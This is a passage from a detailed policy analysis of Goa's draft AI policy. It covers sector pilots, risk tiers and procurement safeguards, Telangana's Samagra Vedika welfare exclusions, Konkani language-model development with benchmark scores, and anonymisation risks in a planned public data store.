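| Fish prices | Not stated | Price forecast | Not stated |
| Crop advice | Soil, weather and market prices | Advice in Konkani | Cashew, paddy and coconut farmers |
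| Pest detection | Phone photographs | Likely pest or disease | Farmers |
| Irrigation advice | Satellite images | Watering advice | Farmers |
| Mine monitoring | Satellite images | Possible breaches | Officials, who must confirm them |
| Water quality | Not stated | Forecasts for rivers and lakes | Not stated |

The draft puts the number of fishing households at about 300. That looks like a mistake, perhaps a missing zero, because a national census of marine fisheries counted more than 2,000 fishing families in Goa in 2010. Fishing crews can already get some of this advice from the Indian National Centre for Ocean Information Services, a central government agency. It issues fishing-zone forecasts based on satellite readings of sea temperature and of chlorophyll, a sign of the plankton that attracts fish. A Goan system would be more useful delivering those forecasts in spoken Konkani than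 trying to replace them.

The price forecasts could help crews decide when and where to land their catch. But if only traders have the forecasts, they could use them to offer crews less, so it matters that the draft does not identify the users.

For farmers, the department is following Kerala's KATHIR platform, which offers weather-based advice and soil testing. The draft reports that Kerala has launched the app, but not whether farmers who use it harvest or earn more.

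A larger test took place in 2025, when India's agriculture ministry used AI models to forecast the local arrival of the monsoon, which tells farmers when they can safely sow. The ministry sent the forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. That is a high response to a text message, but the changes were self-reported and the surveys did not measure harvests. The forecasts were also much simpler than the advice Goa plans to give, because every farmer in an area can use the same forecast, while advice on soil or irrigation has to suit a particular field.

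Goa may not have the data for that yet. The state's agriculture directorate still lacks comprehensive maps showing which farmland is being cultivated, according to Dias (2026), in *Goa lacks mapped data on cultivated and fallow land*. Without them, an irrigation system could send advice about fields that no one is farming. Satellite images could help the directorate draw the maps, so it would make sense to map the land first and offer advice on individual fields later. Pest detection from photographs doesn't depend on the maps and could start sooner.

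In 2018 the Supreme Court cancelled 88 iron-ore mining leases in Goa because the state had renewed them unlawfully. Under the draft, satellites would monitor "approved mining activities" in the Western Ghats, the mountain range along the state's eastern side, and a dashboard would track whether every lease meets its environmental conditions. An official would have to confirm any breach before the state took action.

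Repeated satellite images can show a pit growing past its boundary or a waste dump spreading into forest. They are less useful for checking how much ore leaves a mine by truck. Monsoon cloud also blocks ordinary cameras for weeks at a time, although radar satellites can image the ground through it. The plan's wording leaves a bigger gap, because illegal mining can also happen where there is no approved mine. Extending the monitoring to the land between leases would probably cost little, since the same images usually cover it.

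## Risk tiers, human review and purchasing rules

The April draft of the policy would require state bodies to put each AI system they buy, build or use into one of four risk tiers, which would determine the safeguards that apply. Under the draft, satellite monitoring of mines is high-risk when an alert can lead to enforcement. The cabinet approved the policy on 20 November 2026. A press release about the decision, Business Standard's *Goa Cabinet approves Goa AI Policy 2026 and five flagship schemes* (2026), covers training, startups and computing but not the tiers, so the April draft is still the best guide to them.

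### The four tiers

| Tier | Definition | The draft's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses that the state will not buy, deploy or allow in public functions it controls | Social scoring of citizens; untargeted mass scraping of biometric data; emotion recognition for routine monitoring in education or at work; intimate images made without consent; impersonating officials without authorisation and disclosure |
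| High-risk | Systems that "materially influence" decisions about rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Triage and diagnostic support in public hospitals; student assessment; scoring for benefits or subsidies; mine monitoring that triggers enforcement; police tools; some generative AI in public services |
| Medium-risk | Systems that improve operations but could affect safety or rights | Tourism crowd management; traffic routing that affects emergency response; checks on building plans |
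| Low-risk | Internal productivity and analytics tools with no direct effect on citizens | None |

The boundary between high and medium risk matters most because the draft sets no conditions specific to the medium tier. The boundary is also hard to draw. The draft lists software that checks building plans as medium-risk, even though it influences whether someone may build a house, which is surely a matter of legal standing. The annex of definitions adds "critical infrastructure safety" to the high-risk tier, but the main text doesn't, so a program that predicts when a bridge needs repair could fall into either tier.

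The GoaOnline chatbot's risk tier is also unclear. Public-facing generative AI is high-risk if it can produce "synthetic media", a term that usually means images, audio and video. But the draft's chapter on deepfakes also counts text, which would make an ordinary chatbot high-risk. The cameras used to fine drivers since August are hard to classify too, because they are both a traffic system and a police tool.

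Some of the bans are narrower than they look. The tiers rule out emotion recognition only for "routine monitoring", although the education chapter bans it in schools altogether. No tier names face recognition, even though the IT department cites the tiers as its reason for rejecting face-recognition attendance in schools. One passage promises prohibitions on mass surveillance, but the annex is more permissive, ruling it out only where it lacks a lawful basis, proportionality and documented human oversight.

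The tiers closely resemble those in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act also bans social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and it treats many uses in public benefits, education and policing as high-risk. But Goa's tiers are mainly instructions to the state's own bodies, while the Act is a law that binds private companies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses.

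Under the Act, a supplier can argue that its system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, but it must record its reasons and show them to regulators on request. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption. Goa's draft uses almost the same phrase, "materially influence", but includes neither safeguard.

### Four conditions for high-risk systems

A department could not put a high-risk system into service until it had met four conditions:

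1. Someone has approved an AI Impact Assessment.
2. A Human Oversight Plan is in place.
3. The IT department has received documentation of the model and of the data behind it.
4. The system's security and logging meet the "State AI Assurance Standard".

These conditions are sensible, but each has a gap. The draft does not specify who approves an assessment. If the department that wants the system also approves the assessment, the assessment could become a formality. Departments would not have to publish their assessments either, although an annual report would summarise the state's register of AI risks.

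The draft doesn't define a Human Oversight Plan. Presumably the plan would name the people who check and can overrule a system's outputs. It should also state how many cases each person reviews in a day and what information they have besides the software's answer, because these largely determine whether they notice mistakes.

Before using any high-risk system, departments would have to file documentation describing what the model does, how well it performs and where its data came from. But model cards and datasheets, the usual formats for such documentation, become mandatory in purchasing only in the phase that starts in April 2027.

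The fourth condition refers to a standard that appears nowhere else in the draft. No one has the job of writing it, and it has no deadline. Under a strict reading, the state could not start using any high-risk system until the standard existed. The logging requirement is still worth having, since a record of what the software produced may be the only way to reconstruct a disputed decision.

The September 2026 deadline for the assessment process fell two months before the cabinet approved the policy. The timetable's second phase is listed as starting in January 2026, before the first phase, but that date is probably a misprint for January 2027. The government aims to sort all its systems into risk tiers by December 2027, so systems already in use could run unclassified for another year.

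### Enforcement through purchasing

A department would have to prepare a Technical Assessment Memorandum for any AI purchase above ₹10 lakh (₹1 million). The draft does not specify what the memorandum must contain or who reads it. Price is a poor guide to risk. A department could buy an ₹8 lakh tool for scoring benefit claims without a memorandum, but would need one for a ₹50 lakh system that summarises internal files. The cheaper tool would still have to meet the four conditions if the department classified it correctly.

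Infotech Corporation of Goa, the state's designated agency for buying information technology, would handle most of the enforcement. The draft calls it the "primary enforcement chokepoint". Infotech would put standard clauses on risk classification, impact assessments, model documentation, audit rights and incident reporting into every tender and into the terms for joining its list of approved vendors. This could work well, because a company that refuses to let auditors examine its software would be unable to bid.

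The purchasing check works only when there is a tender. Without one, a department can still build its own system, accept a free pilot or switch on an AI feature in software it already licenses. It is unclear whether an arrangement like the one with Goa Electronics Limited for the GoaOnline chatbot would go through Infotech. Departments must also classify systems they develop themselves, but no purchasing officer would ask whether they had.

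The outside audits, whether yearly or after an incident, could use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, to reduce the burden on vendors. A company can meet that standard and still sell a model that works badly on Goan records, so the state would need to test accuracy separately.

It is also unclear who would pay for assessments, audits and testing. The draft has a budget line for them but leaves the amount blank. According to the press release on the cabinet's decision, 60 per cent of the policy's money is for training, 20 per cent for startups and 20 per cent for infrastructure, with no separate share for checks. Departments may have to find the money themselves, which would give them a reason to avoid the high-risk tier.

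Vendors that break the rules risk losing payment and future contracts, but the draft has no comparable penalty for a department that skips an assessment or lets officials approve the software's answers without reading the files.

The draft refers to an AI Procurement Schedule, an AI Procurement Framework and an AI Procurement Toolkit without explaining how they differ. It also gives two deadlines for the toolkit, 2027 and 2029. The earlier date is probably the intended one, because by 2029 the three-year policy would be about to expire, and Infotech would have been issuing tenders for most of that period without the model tender clause that is due with the toolkit.

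The framework would also involve "monitoring compliance with the GDPR and AI Act". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are both EU laws, and India has no AI Act of its own. Neither would normally apply to a Goan department that serves Goan residents, though a vendor that also sells in Europe may have to comply with both there. The DPDP Act is the data protection law that binds the state. The reference to European laws looks like text copied from a template. Goa could write European standards into a contract, but Infotech's staff would then have to judge compliance with two long foreign laws without a European regulator to help them.

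### The bodies in charge

The IT department would coordinate AI projects across the government, hold the documentation on high-risk systems and report on progress every year. It would therefore both promote and supervise AI. The AI Advisory Council, the policy's top body, would meet at least once a quarter, but most of its members would be ministers and officials, so it is unlikely to provide much of a check on the department.

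The policy gives some of the most important duties to the Goa AI Authority. The Authority would publish the purchasing framework and the Risk Classification Schedule, the official list that assigns uses to tiers, and keep a register of impact assessments for systems that can make deepfakes. But the chapter on institutions does not mention it, though it covers the Council, the IT department, a state company to run the AI Lab, a Chief Data Officer and the police Cyber Cell. The Authority otherwise appears only in a budget line for staff, a plan to create it by executive order by the end of 2026, and a table that lists it as "Goa AI Authority (once constituted)".

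The draft does not specify who would lead the Authority, whether it could overrule a department or whether it would be separate from the IT department. An executive order could be issued quickly, but a government could withdraw it just as quickly.

Neighbouring Maharashtra has been clearer about its AI policy. It has set up a steering committee under the state's top civil servant, an executive committee that approves incentives and a technical committee that assesses proposals, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects* (2026). These committees seem to deal mainly with strategy and money, so they don't solve the problem of supervising risky systems, but a company can tell who will decide on its proposal.

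Each department would choose a senior official as its AI Nodal Officer, who would coordinate its use of AI, send an annual adoption plan to the IT department and ensure compliance with the policy. An officer whose superiors want more AI projects may find it awkward to delay one. Giving the compliance job to someone else, perhaps in the finance or legal branch, would cost little.

### A subsidy score from idea to appeal

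Suppose the fisheries department wants software to score applicants for a grant to replace old boat engines, and expects to pay ₹25 lakh for it. Under the draft, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The department includes the project in its annual AI plan. If the system is commissioned in 2027 or later, the AI Nodal Officer also signs an "AI Readiness Declaration" before the purchase.
2. The department classifies the software as high-risk. This is easy, because the draft lists subsidy scoring by name.
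3. Officials write the AI Impact Assessment. A good one would ask whether the state's boat records are accurate, and whether widows score badly because the boat is still registered to a dead husband.
4. The price is above ₹10 lakh, so the department prepares a memorandum. Infotech then issues a tender with the standard clauses.
5. The department writes its Human Oversight Plan, files the documentation and checks the security and logging.
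6. A fisherman applies and gets a low score. An official has to review the case and give an explanation before refusing the grant.
7. The fisherman can complain through an AI Complaints Channel, which the state would add to its existing grievance system.

The official's review in step 6 comes from the draft's rule that AI may not be "the sole basis for any adverse administrative decision". The rule is in the part on urban management, but its wording is general, and another clause requires human oversight in welfare, healthcare and law enforcement. Europe's GDPR has a similar rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Goa's draft doesn't address heavy reliance on a score, so an official who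 always follows the score may still comply with the rule's wording.

A department could also avoid the rule without meaning to. Say 2,000 people apply and the department has money for 800 grants. If officials work down the list from the highest score, the money runs out before they reach the fisherman. Nobody has formally refused his application, so it is debatable whether there was an "adverse decision" to review.

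In step 2, the department could also put the system in the medium tier by calling the score a "priority ranking" and arguing that officials make the real decision. No one has an explicit duty to check the classification. The IT department receives documentation only for high-risk systems, so it might never see the file. Infotech would see the classification in the tender, but the draft does not give it the power to change it. The state could fix much of this by publishing a list of every system with its tier and a paragraph of reasons, so that journalists, rival vendors and fishing unions could object.

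The design is weakest in how it protects applicants like the fisherman. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, but the draft has no similar rule that tells applicants when software has scored them. They might learn this from the official's explanation, but only if the official mentions it. The draft sets no deadline for answering a complaint and doesn't guarantee that someone new will look at the case, whereas a person who reports a deepfake would get an acknowledgement within 24 hours. Beyond the complaints channel, the fisherman could file a right-to-information request or petition the High Court, though few people would go to court over a boat engine.

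### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, has already used software to decide who appears eligible for welfare. Its system, Samagra Vedika, combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each person. The state built it in 2016 for police in the state capital, Hyderabad, and tested it in the distribution of subsidised food the same year. By 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

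Names and addresses vary from one Indian database to another, so the software estimates which records belong to the same person. It then checks those records against a scheme's rules. A family with a car, for example, cannot get a food security card, which entitles poor households to cheap grain. If the software links a stranger's car to a family, the family looks ineligible.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, was denied subsidised food after software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Bee traced the car's real owner with help from a local charity and took the evidence to officials. They accepted that the software was wrong but then refused her the food card, wrongly saying that the family's income was too high. In January 2024, after more than seven years without the food, Bee was still waiting.

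Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Not all of these were mistakes, and some of the cancellations came before Samagra Vedika existed. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to physically verify the cancelled cards, The News Minute reported. About 492,000 people applied for verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent.

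That percentage is a shaky estimate of the error rate. People with a good case were probably more likely to apply, which would push it up. But many who had wrongly lost their cards may have died, moved or given up, and officials who trusted the software may have rejected good applications a second time. The count is more useful, because more than 15,000 households had to wait for a court order to get a card that officials then agreed they should have.

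Jayesh Ranjan, principal secretary of the state's IT department, defended the system. He said that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption, and that departments had found "very high levels of accuracy" in samples. Corruption is a serious concern, since a local official who can demand a bribe for a food card also keeps poor families from eating. But the accuracy claim is impossible to verify. The state refused a right-to-information request for the source code and data formats, saying that the company behind the system had rights over them. Amnesty International (2024) found such systems extremely hard to investigate without transparency or regulation.

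Telangana kept using the technology. South First reported in January 2024 that the state would use Samagra Vedika for new ration cards. A year later, Telangana Today's *Telangana government to issue new ration cards from January 26* (2025) reported that officials would identify recipients through checks "at field level", which suggests some return to visits. Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the state was issuing smart ration cards with QR codes to 10.5 million families.

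Similar checks, called "360-degree" verification, have spread to housing, though reports on housing don't say whether the software is Samagra Vedika. One round covered 12,700 people the state had picked for housing aid and ruled out 1,950, or 15 per cent, according to NewsMeter's *1.73 lakh Indiramma Houses underway in Telangana; 5,000 set for handover soon*. Checks can be especially harmful when they come late. Telangana Today's *Beneficiary loses Indiramma housing aid midway in Telangana’s Bhongir* (2025) describes how Peethla Raju lost the aid partway through building a house, and was left with the debt, because officials had found a six-year-old vehicle in Raju's name.

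In the town of Jammikunta, local officials put forward 500 names for public housing, and an AI-based survey then led senior officials to strike out 152 of them. The Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported in July 2026 that staff were showing rejected applicants the land, bank deposits and other assets recorded in their names. Applicants who get a document stating that the assets are not theirs can return in the second round. This is better than what Bee faced, because applicants can see the record used against them. But they still have to disprove it, and they lose their place in the first round even if the software was wrong. Many of the 152 may really own the assets, in which case the survey has freed homes for poorer families.

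Telangana's next plan goes further. In May 2026 Chief Minister A. Revanth Reddy ordered a single card for all welfare schemes, backed by AI profiles of residents, partly to "eliminate human interface", according to Asianet Newsable's *Telangana to Launch AI-based Unified Card for All Welfare Schemes* (2026). Fewer meetings with officials could reduce delays and bribes, but could also remove the person who might have questioned a record showing that a garlic peeler owned a car.

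The same kind of data can help to find people whom welfare schemes have missed. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) describes a "Family Score" that IIT Kanpur, an engineering institute, has developed and demonstrated with the state of Andhra Pradesh. The score uses existing government records to identify households in need, and is meant to be faster and cheaper than a household survey. A false match does far more harm if it cancels a family's food card than if it only leads to a wasted visit, so Goa's impact assessments should treat those two uses very differently.

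### How often human reviewers catch mistakes

Telangana's Samagra Vedika system already included human review. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but agreeing with it took no extra work. Goa's draft requires human review but doesn't specify who must justify which decisions. Goa could reverse Telangana's arrangement by requiring officials to record evidence other than the software's score for every refusal.

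Experiments suggest that expertise does not fully protect reviewers from following wrong AI advice. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to about 45 per cent. A welfare clerk usually has less training than a radiologist and less time for each case, though deciding whether a family owns a car is also simpler than rating a mammogram.

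Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging evidence among staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had other grounds for judging the risk.

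That probably explains much of the difference from Telangana. Officials there often had little besides the software's answer, and Bee said nobody had come to see the house. A reviewer who looks only at the database that misled the software is likely to make the same mistake. For the boat-engine grant, the official would need information the software didn't have, which could come from phoning the applicant or looking at the boat.

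This takes time, and a department may have bought the software to save time. Suppose the software marks 600 of the 2,000 applicants as ineligible. One official could review their files in 50 hours at five minutes each, but visiting them all would take 300 working days at half a day each, which is more than a year's work. A reasonable compromise is to show each of the 600 applicants the record that counts against them and visit those who dispute it. The department should also visit a random sample of those who don't, because people who can't read or are afraid of officials may not reply.

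The state could also measure its reviewers' performance. If officials overturn none of the first 200 low scores, either the software is extremely accurate or they aren't really checking. Auditors could find out which by adding a few files with known errors to the ones under review. The draft's targets cover the number of completed assessments, audits, complaints and incidents, but not how often a person overrules the software.

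### Contracts or a law

There is a good case for Goa's light approach. The state can change a tender clause in weeks, while a new act could take years and might conflict with whatever Parliament passes. Vendors also have a financial reason to heed the state when it is their customer. Goa has few specialists, and concentrating the checks in one purchasing agency makes better use of them than training an inspector in every department. Lighter rules for the lower tiers help small local firms, which can't afford the legal help that large vendors can.

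Contracts can solve problems that a general law might not cover. Telangana could not, or would not, release the code of Samagra Vedika because a company had rights over it. A clause agreed before the purchase could have given the state the right to publish test results and let outsiders examine the system. Goa's planned audit rights would provide part of this, and the state could easily add a right to publish.

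Goa could also forbid contracts that pay a vendor according to the number of people removed from a scheme, and deduct money for each wrongful removal. Posidex Technologies, the company behind Samagra Vedika, advertises that it can save state governments a few hundred crore rupees a year. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigation's reporters that governments have to find enough fraud to justify the cost of such systems, which encourages them to accept more wrongful exclusions.

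The main objection is that only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a vendor hides a fault, the state can withhold payment, but a fisherman who lost a grant can't sue under the tender clause. The state may also be unwilling to act if ending the contract would leave a department without software it relies on. In Telangana, much of the harm came from officials who refused to believe the people in front of them, which no clause in the vendor's contract would have changed.

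Purchasing rules are a sensible way to control vendors, but Goa also needs rules for its own officials. Without waiting for a national AI law, the government could order departments to tell people when software has scored them, show them the records it used, and keep paying an existing benefit until a person has decided the appeal. Goa's legislature could later put the same duties into a short act on state benefits. An act would be harder for a future government to drop than an order, and easier for a resident to enforce in court.

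## The Konkani language model, public data and computing power

The draft sets out a "Konkani-first strategy" for digital services, based on a large language model (LLM), the text-generating software behind chatbots. It also provides for a public store of government data and about 100 GPUs.

### Why Konkani comes first

A 1987 act made Konkani the sole official language of Goa, according to the Government of Goa's *Konkani Official Language Day Celebrated* (2026), although the act also lets the state use Marathi. In the 2011 census, about two-thirds of Goa's residents gave Konkani as their mother tongue, but the state still does much of its paperwork in English. As an example, Khaunte said in The Goan's *Goa launches BHASHINI workshop to boost Konkani AI, voice-based citizen services* (2026) that the department preparing the official Konkani gazette uploads other departments' notifications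 in English. He wants farmers to get them in Konkani.

Companies have little commercial reason to support Konkani, which is a fair argument for public funding. India had about 2.26 million native Konkani speakers in 2011, more than half of them outside Goa, compared with more than 500 million native Hindi speakers. Many Konkani speakers also read English, Marathi or Kannada, so a company loses few customers by not offering Konkani.

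Konkani writers also use several scripts. News Nation's *Goa University To Digitise And Transliterate Konkani Texts* lists five: Devanagari, Roman, Kannada, Malayalam and Perso-Arabic. Goa's official script is Devanagari, which Hindi and Marathi also use, but many Goan Catholics write Konkani in the Roman script, known as Romi. Software trained only on Devanagari may handle complaints typed in Romi poorly. The draft doesn't specify which scripts the state's model must handle. This omission is sensitive because Romi writers have campaigned for decades for their script to have equal legal status.

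Konkani has little digital text in any script. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 13,000 exam questions in 11 Indian languages, classes it as "extremely low-resource". The best of the 20 models tested averaged 58 per cent across the 11 languages.

Official Konkani, which a government chatbot needs most, is especially hard to find. Goa University (2023) noted in the minutes of a translation project that the university had a file of administrative correspondence in Konkani, but that someone had to trace it. The project also needed an official body authorized to approve new words. The state was still preparing scientific and technical terms in July 2026, according to the Government of Goa (2026). If officials haven't agreed on a Konkani term for "consent manager", a chatbot will have to invent its own.

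### How developers build a model for such a language

Developers start by collecting text and speech. BHASHINI, the central government's translation programme, had no digital data for some languages. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) that fieldworkers showed speakers pictures, then recorded and translated what they said about them. BHASHINI also asks volunteers to read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate text, label images and check one another's work on its *Bhasha Daan* website. An undated count on the site shows fewer than 8,000 participants in the most popular activity, across all languages.

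Another option is to pay contributors. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, offered each contributor ₹500 when it worked with Goa University to record the dialect of Tiswadi, the subdistrict around the state capital, according to Gomantak Times' *Join IIT Madras’ project on AI technology for Goa’s Konkani language*. Payment can help reach older and rural speakers, who are less likely to volunteer through a website.

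The cheapest method is to have another AI model write the examples. Fernandes and Patkar tried this at Don Bosco College of Engineering in Goa (*Konkani LLM*, 2026). They first trained models on 15,000 text-correction exercises based on Wikipedia and other training examples, using software to convert text into Roman and Kannada script. Those models wrote badly formed sentences, partly because the conversion introduced pronunciation errors. The researchers then used Google's Gemini to generate about 106,000 examples in three scripts, including short lessons on food, family and verb tenses. The drawback is that the new model also learns any mistakes in Gemini's Konkani.

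Next, developers adapt an existing multilingual model, because training one from nothing would take far more Konkani text than exists. Fernandes and Patkar used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the large grids of numbers inside the model, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin grids, *r* is their width and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The researchers set *r* to 64 and *α* to 128. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million numbers, *B* and *A* together have only 524,288, or about 3 per cent. This makes training cheap, but a small correction can teach the model only so much. The researchers expected heavier training to work better and lacked the time and money to try it.

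Adapted models often switch to Marathi or Hindi, which are related to Konkani and far more common in training data. They can also produce fluent nonsense. When asked for ways to say "Did you have your lunch?", one of the college's smaller models produced a sentence that it translated as "Is your food back again". Testers who speak Konkani therefore need to check the model in each script and dialect before the public uses it.

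Finally, developers connect the model to a service. A chatbot should look up facts such as fees and deadlines in government records, since a language model doesn't reproduce them reliably on its own. A voice service needs two more programs, one to turn speech into text and another to read the answer aloud. If each of the three stages handled 90 per cent of requests correctly, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 73 per cent of requests would pass through all three without a mistake.

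### Test results for Konkani

The earlier baseline is IndicTrans2, a free translation model that AI4Bharat released in 2023. It covers all 22 languages listed in India's Constitution, including Konkani in Devanagari, but it can't answer questions. Fernandes and Patkar tested general chatbot models and models they had adapted themselves, but not IndicTrans2, on translating 200 Konkani sentences into English. The two measures in the table, BLEU and chrF++, score a model's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference translation. BLEU matches words and phrases, while chrF++ mainly matches strings of letters.

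| Model | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 86.8 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, adapted to Konkani | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 5.6 | 25.8 |

The adapted Qwen model is the most encouraging result for Goa. A local college used a modest budget and machine-written training data to turn a free model that could barely process Konkani into one that performed fairly close to GPT-5.2. The commercial models now have newer versions, which probably do better.

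Gemini Flash's score is suspiciously high, because good translators usually choose different words from the reference. The researchers wrote the test sentences in Romi, then converted them into the other scripts and translated them into English. Gemini Flash also scored 78 when converting Romi to Devanagari but only 44 in the opposite direction. One explanation is that the researchers used a Gemini model to prepare part of the test, which would mean Gemini Flash's answers were compared partly with Gemini output.

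The translation test also measures how well a model reads Konkani, while a chatbot has to write it. To test writing, the researchers asked Gemini to mark the adapted models out of five. The adapted Qwen model got 4.4 for simple chat in Devanagari and 2.8 for creative writing. Gemini had also written the training lessons, so it may have favoured models that imitate its style. Adaptation also made some models worse at particular tasks. The largest Gemma model's BLEU score for converting Kannada script into Devanagari fell from 25.6 to 15.9.

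Speech recognition is much weaker. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared four systems, whose error rates ranged from 53.5 to 80.9 per cent for Konkani but were all about 14 per cent for Hindi. The Konkani test used only about 11 minutes of audio, so a few unusual speakers could have changed the result considerably.

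The standard measure also exaggerates the problem because it counts acceptable alternative spellings as errors. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) proposes a version that accepts any valid spelling, and finds that words have an average of 1.3 to 3.2 spellings, depending on the language. Spelling alone probably can't explain the large gap between Konkani and Hindi. Until recognition improves, a Konkani telephone service would do better to offer a short menu of spoken choices than to ask callers to describe their problem freely.

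### The work with BHASHINI

The draft bases the state's model on the agreement that the IT department and BHASHINI signed in August 2025, and commits the state to releasing the model as open source. The planned partners are Goa University and Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr, a Jesuit research institute for Konkani. The state would also seek advice from AI4Bharat, from IIT Kanpur, whose translation systems include Konkani, and from a central institute in Manipur that has worked on Manipuri. Sarvam AI has offered to develop public services with the state, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Attracts Support from Sarvam AI*. The draft doesn't mention the Don Bosco team, which had already put its models online.

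On 17 July 2026 the IT department and BHASHINI opened a workshop in Panaji to train officials to use language tools. BHASHINI demonstrated translation, speech recognition, synthetic speech and conversion between scripts, and a separate session covered expanding the Konkani datasets, according to IANS's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026).

BHASHINI then launched a Konkani LLM for text and speech at a conference in Panaji on 22 and 23 October, according to The Navhind Times' *Konkani language model launched at Goa AI Tech Conclave* (2026). The model is still in development. Patnaik reported that by 1 December the state was running a pilot campaign, Data Daan ("data donation"), that asked residents, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute and check Konkani material. Releasing an early version is sensible. Nag says people keep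 contributing once they see a useful service, and BHASHINI collects data in rounds for that reason. The state could show progress by publishing the model's scores in each script next to those of IndicTrans2 and the Don Bosco models.

Under the draft, the state would connect the model to government services between April 2027 and March 2028, but the GoaOnline chatbot is due in Konkani by the end of March 2027. The chatbot would therefore have to start with other Konkani software, perhaps BHASHINI's existing translation tools, unless the state connected the model early.

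In an annex table, the IT department describes Goa as the "only state with a dedicated, mandated regional language AI programme". The table also lists a Telugu model in Telangana, a Tamil LLM in Tamil Nadu, Odia language projects in Odisha and tools for Hindi and regional dialects in Rajasthan. The claim might be true if "mandated" means that a state policy requires the work, but the table doesn't show whether the other states' policies do. A second claim, that Goa is the only state with a mandate for a Konkani LLM, is more plausible but much less impressive.

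### The Goa AI Kosh

The Goa AI Kosh would be a store of anonymised government datasets on land, fisheries, health, tourism, climate and transport. Startups, researchers and departments could connect their software to it directly, without negotiating a separate agreement for each dataset. A public catalogue would list the contents, and every department would have to follow standard formats and schedules for updates. Under the draft's timetable, the catalogue and a procedure for releasing data would be ready by March 2027. Goa would also contribute to the national AIKosh, which Prudent Media describes as a repository of non-personal data.

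Much of this data carries little risk. River levels, bus timetables and monthly fish landings reveal almost nothing about individuals, and they could help with the flood warnings and price forecasts planned elsewhere in the draft. Health and land records are riskier because they can identify people even with names removed.

To anonymise a dataset, officials usually delete names, addresses and identity numbers, then make the remaining details less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band. One common standard, *k*-anonymity, requires each combination of identifying details to match at least *k* records. With *k* set at 10, someone who knows a person's age band, sex and village can narrow the search to no fewer than ten records.

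Deleting names from records isn't enough to make them anonymous. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of hospital records without names by matching birth date, sex and postcode with a voter list. India's electoral rolls are public and list each voter's name, age, sex and house number.

Here is an invented example of how easily this could happen in Goa. The Kosh publishes a health survey of 2,000 fishing households without names. Each row gives the village (one of 40), the household's size (five bands), its type of boat (three) and the age of its oldest member (four bands). That makes 40 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 possible combinations. If households were spread evenly at random, the chance that a given household had a combination to itself would be

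$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2400}\right)^{1999} \approx 0.43$$

About 870 of the 2,000 households would be unique. A neighbour who knew a family's boat and the grandmother's approximate age could find the family's row and learn that someone in the house had tuberculosis.

If officials instead grouped the 40 villages into four stretches of coast, there would be only 240 combinations, and the expected number of unique households would drop below one. In real data, unusual families, such as a household of nine with a trawler, would still stand out. Researchers could also no longer tell from the survey which village had the outbreak, which may be what they needed to know. Larger states face the same trade-off, but they can publish figures by district and still have thousands of people in each group. In Goa, even a broad group can be tiny when the data concern a rare disease.

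Datasets that are each safe on their own, such as a health file and a land file, may identify people when combined. Standard formats would help honest researchers, but they would also make the files easier to combine. *k*-anonymity also fails if all ten people in a group have the same illness, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group can then learn their illness without knowing which record is theirs.

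Under the draft, departments would have to document how they anonymise data and assess the remaining risk of re-identification before every release. The draft doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who can refuse a release. It is also unclear how an assessment before each release would work for the "live data streams" also planned for the Kosh. A poor decision would be hard to undo once people had copied the data. If a person remains identifiable, the data still count as personal data under the DPDP Act.

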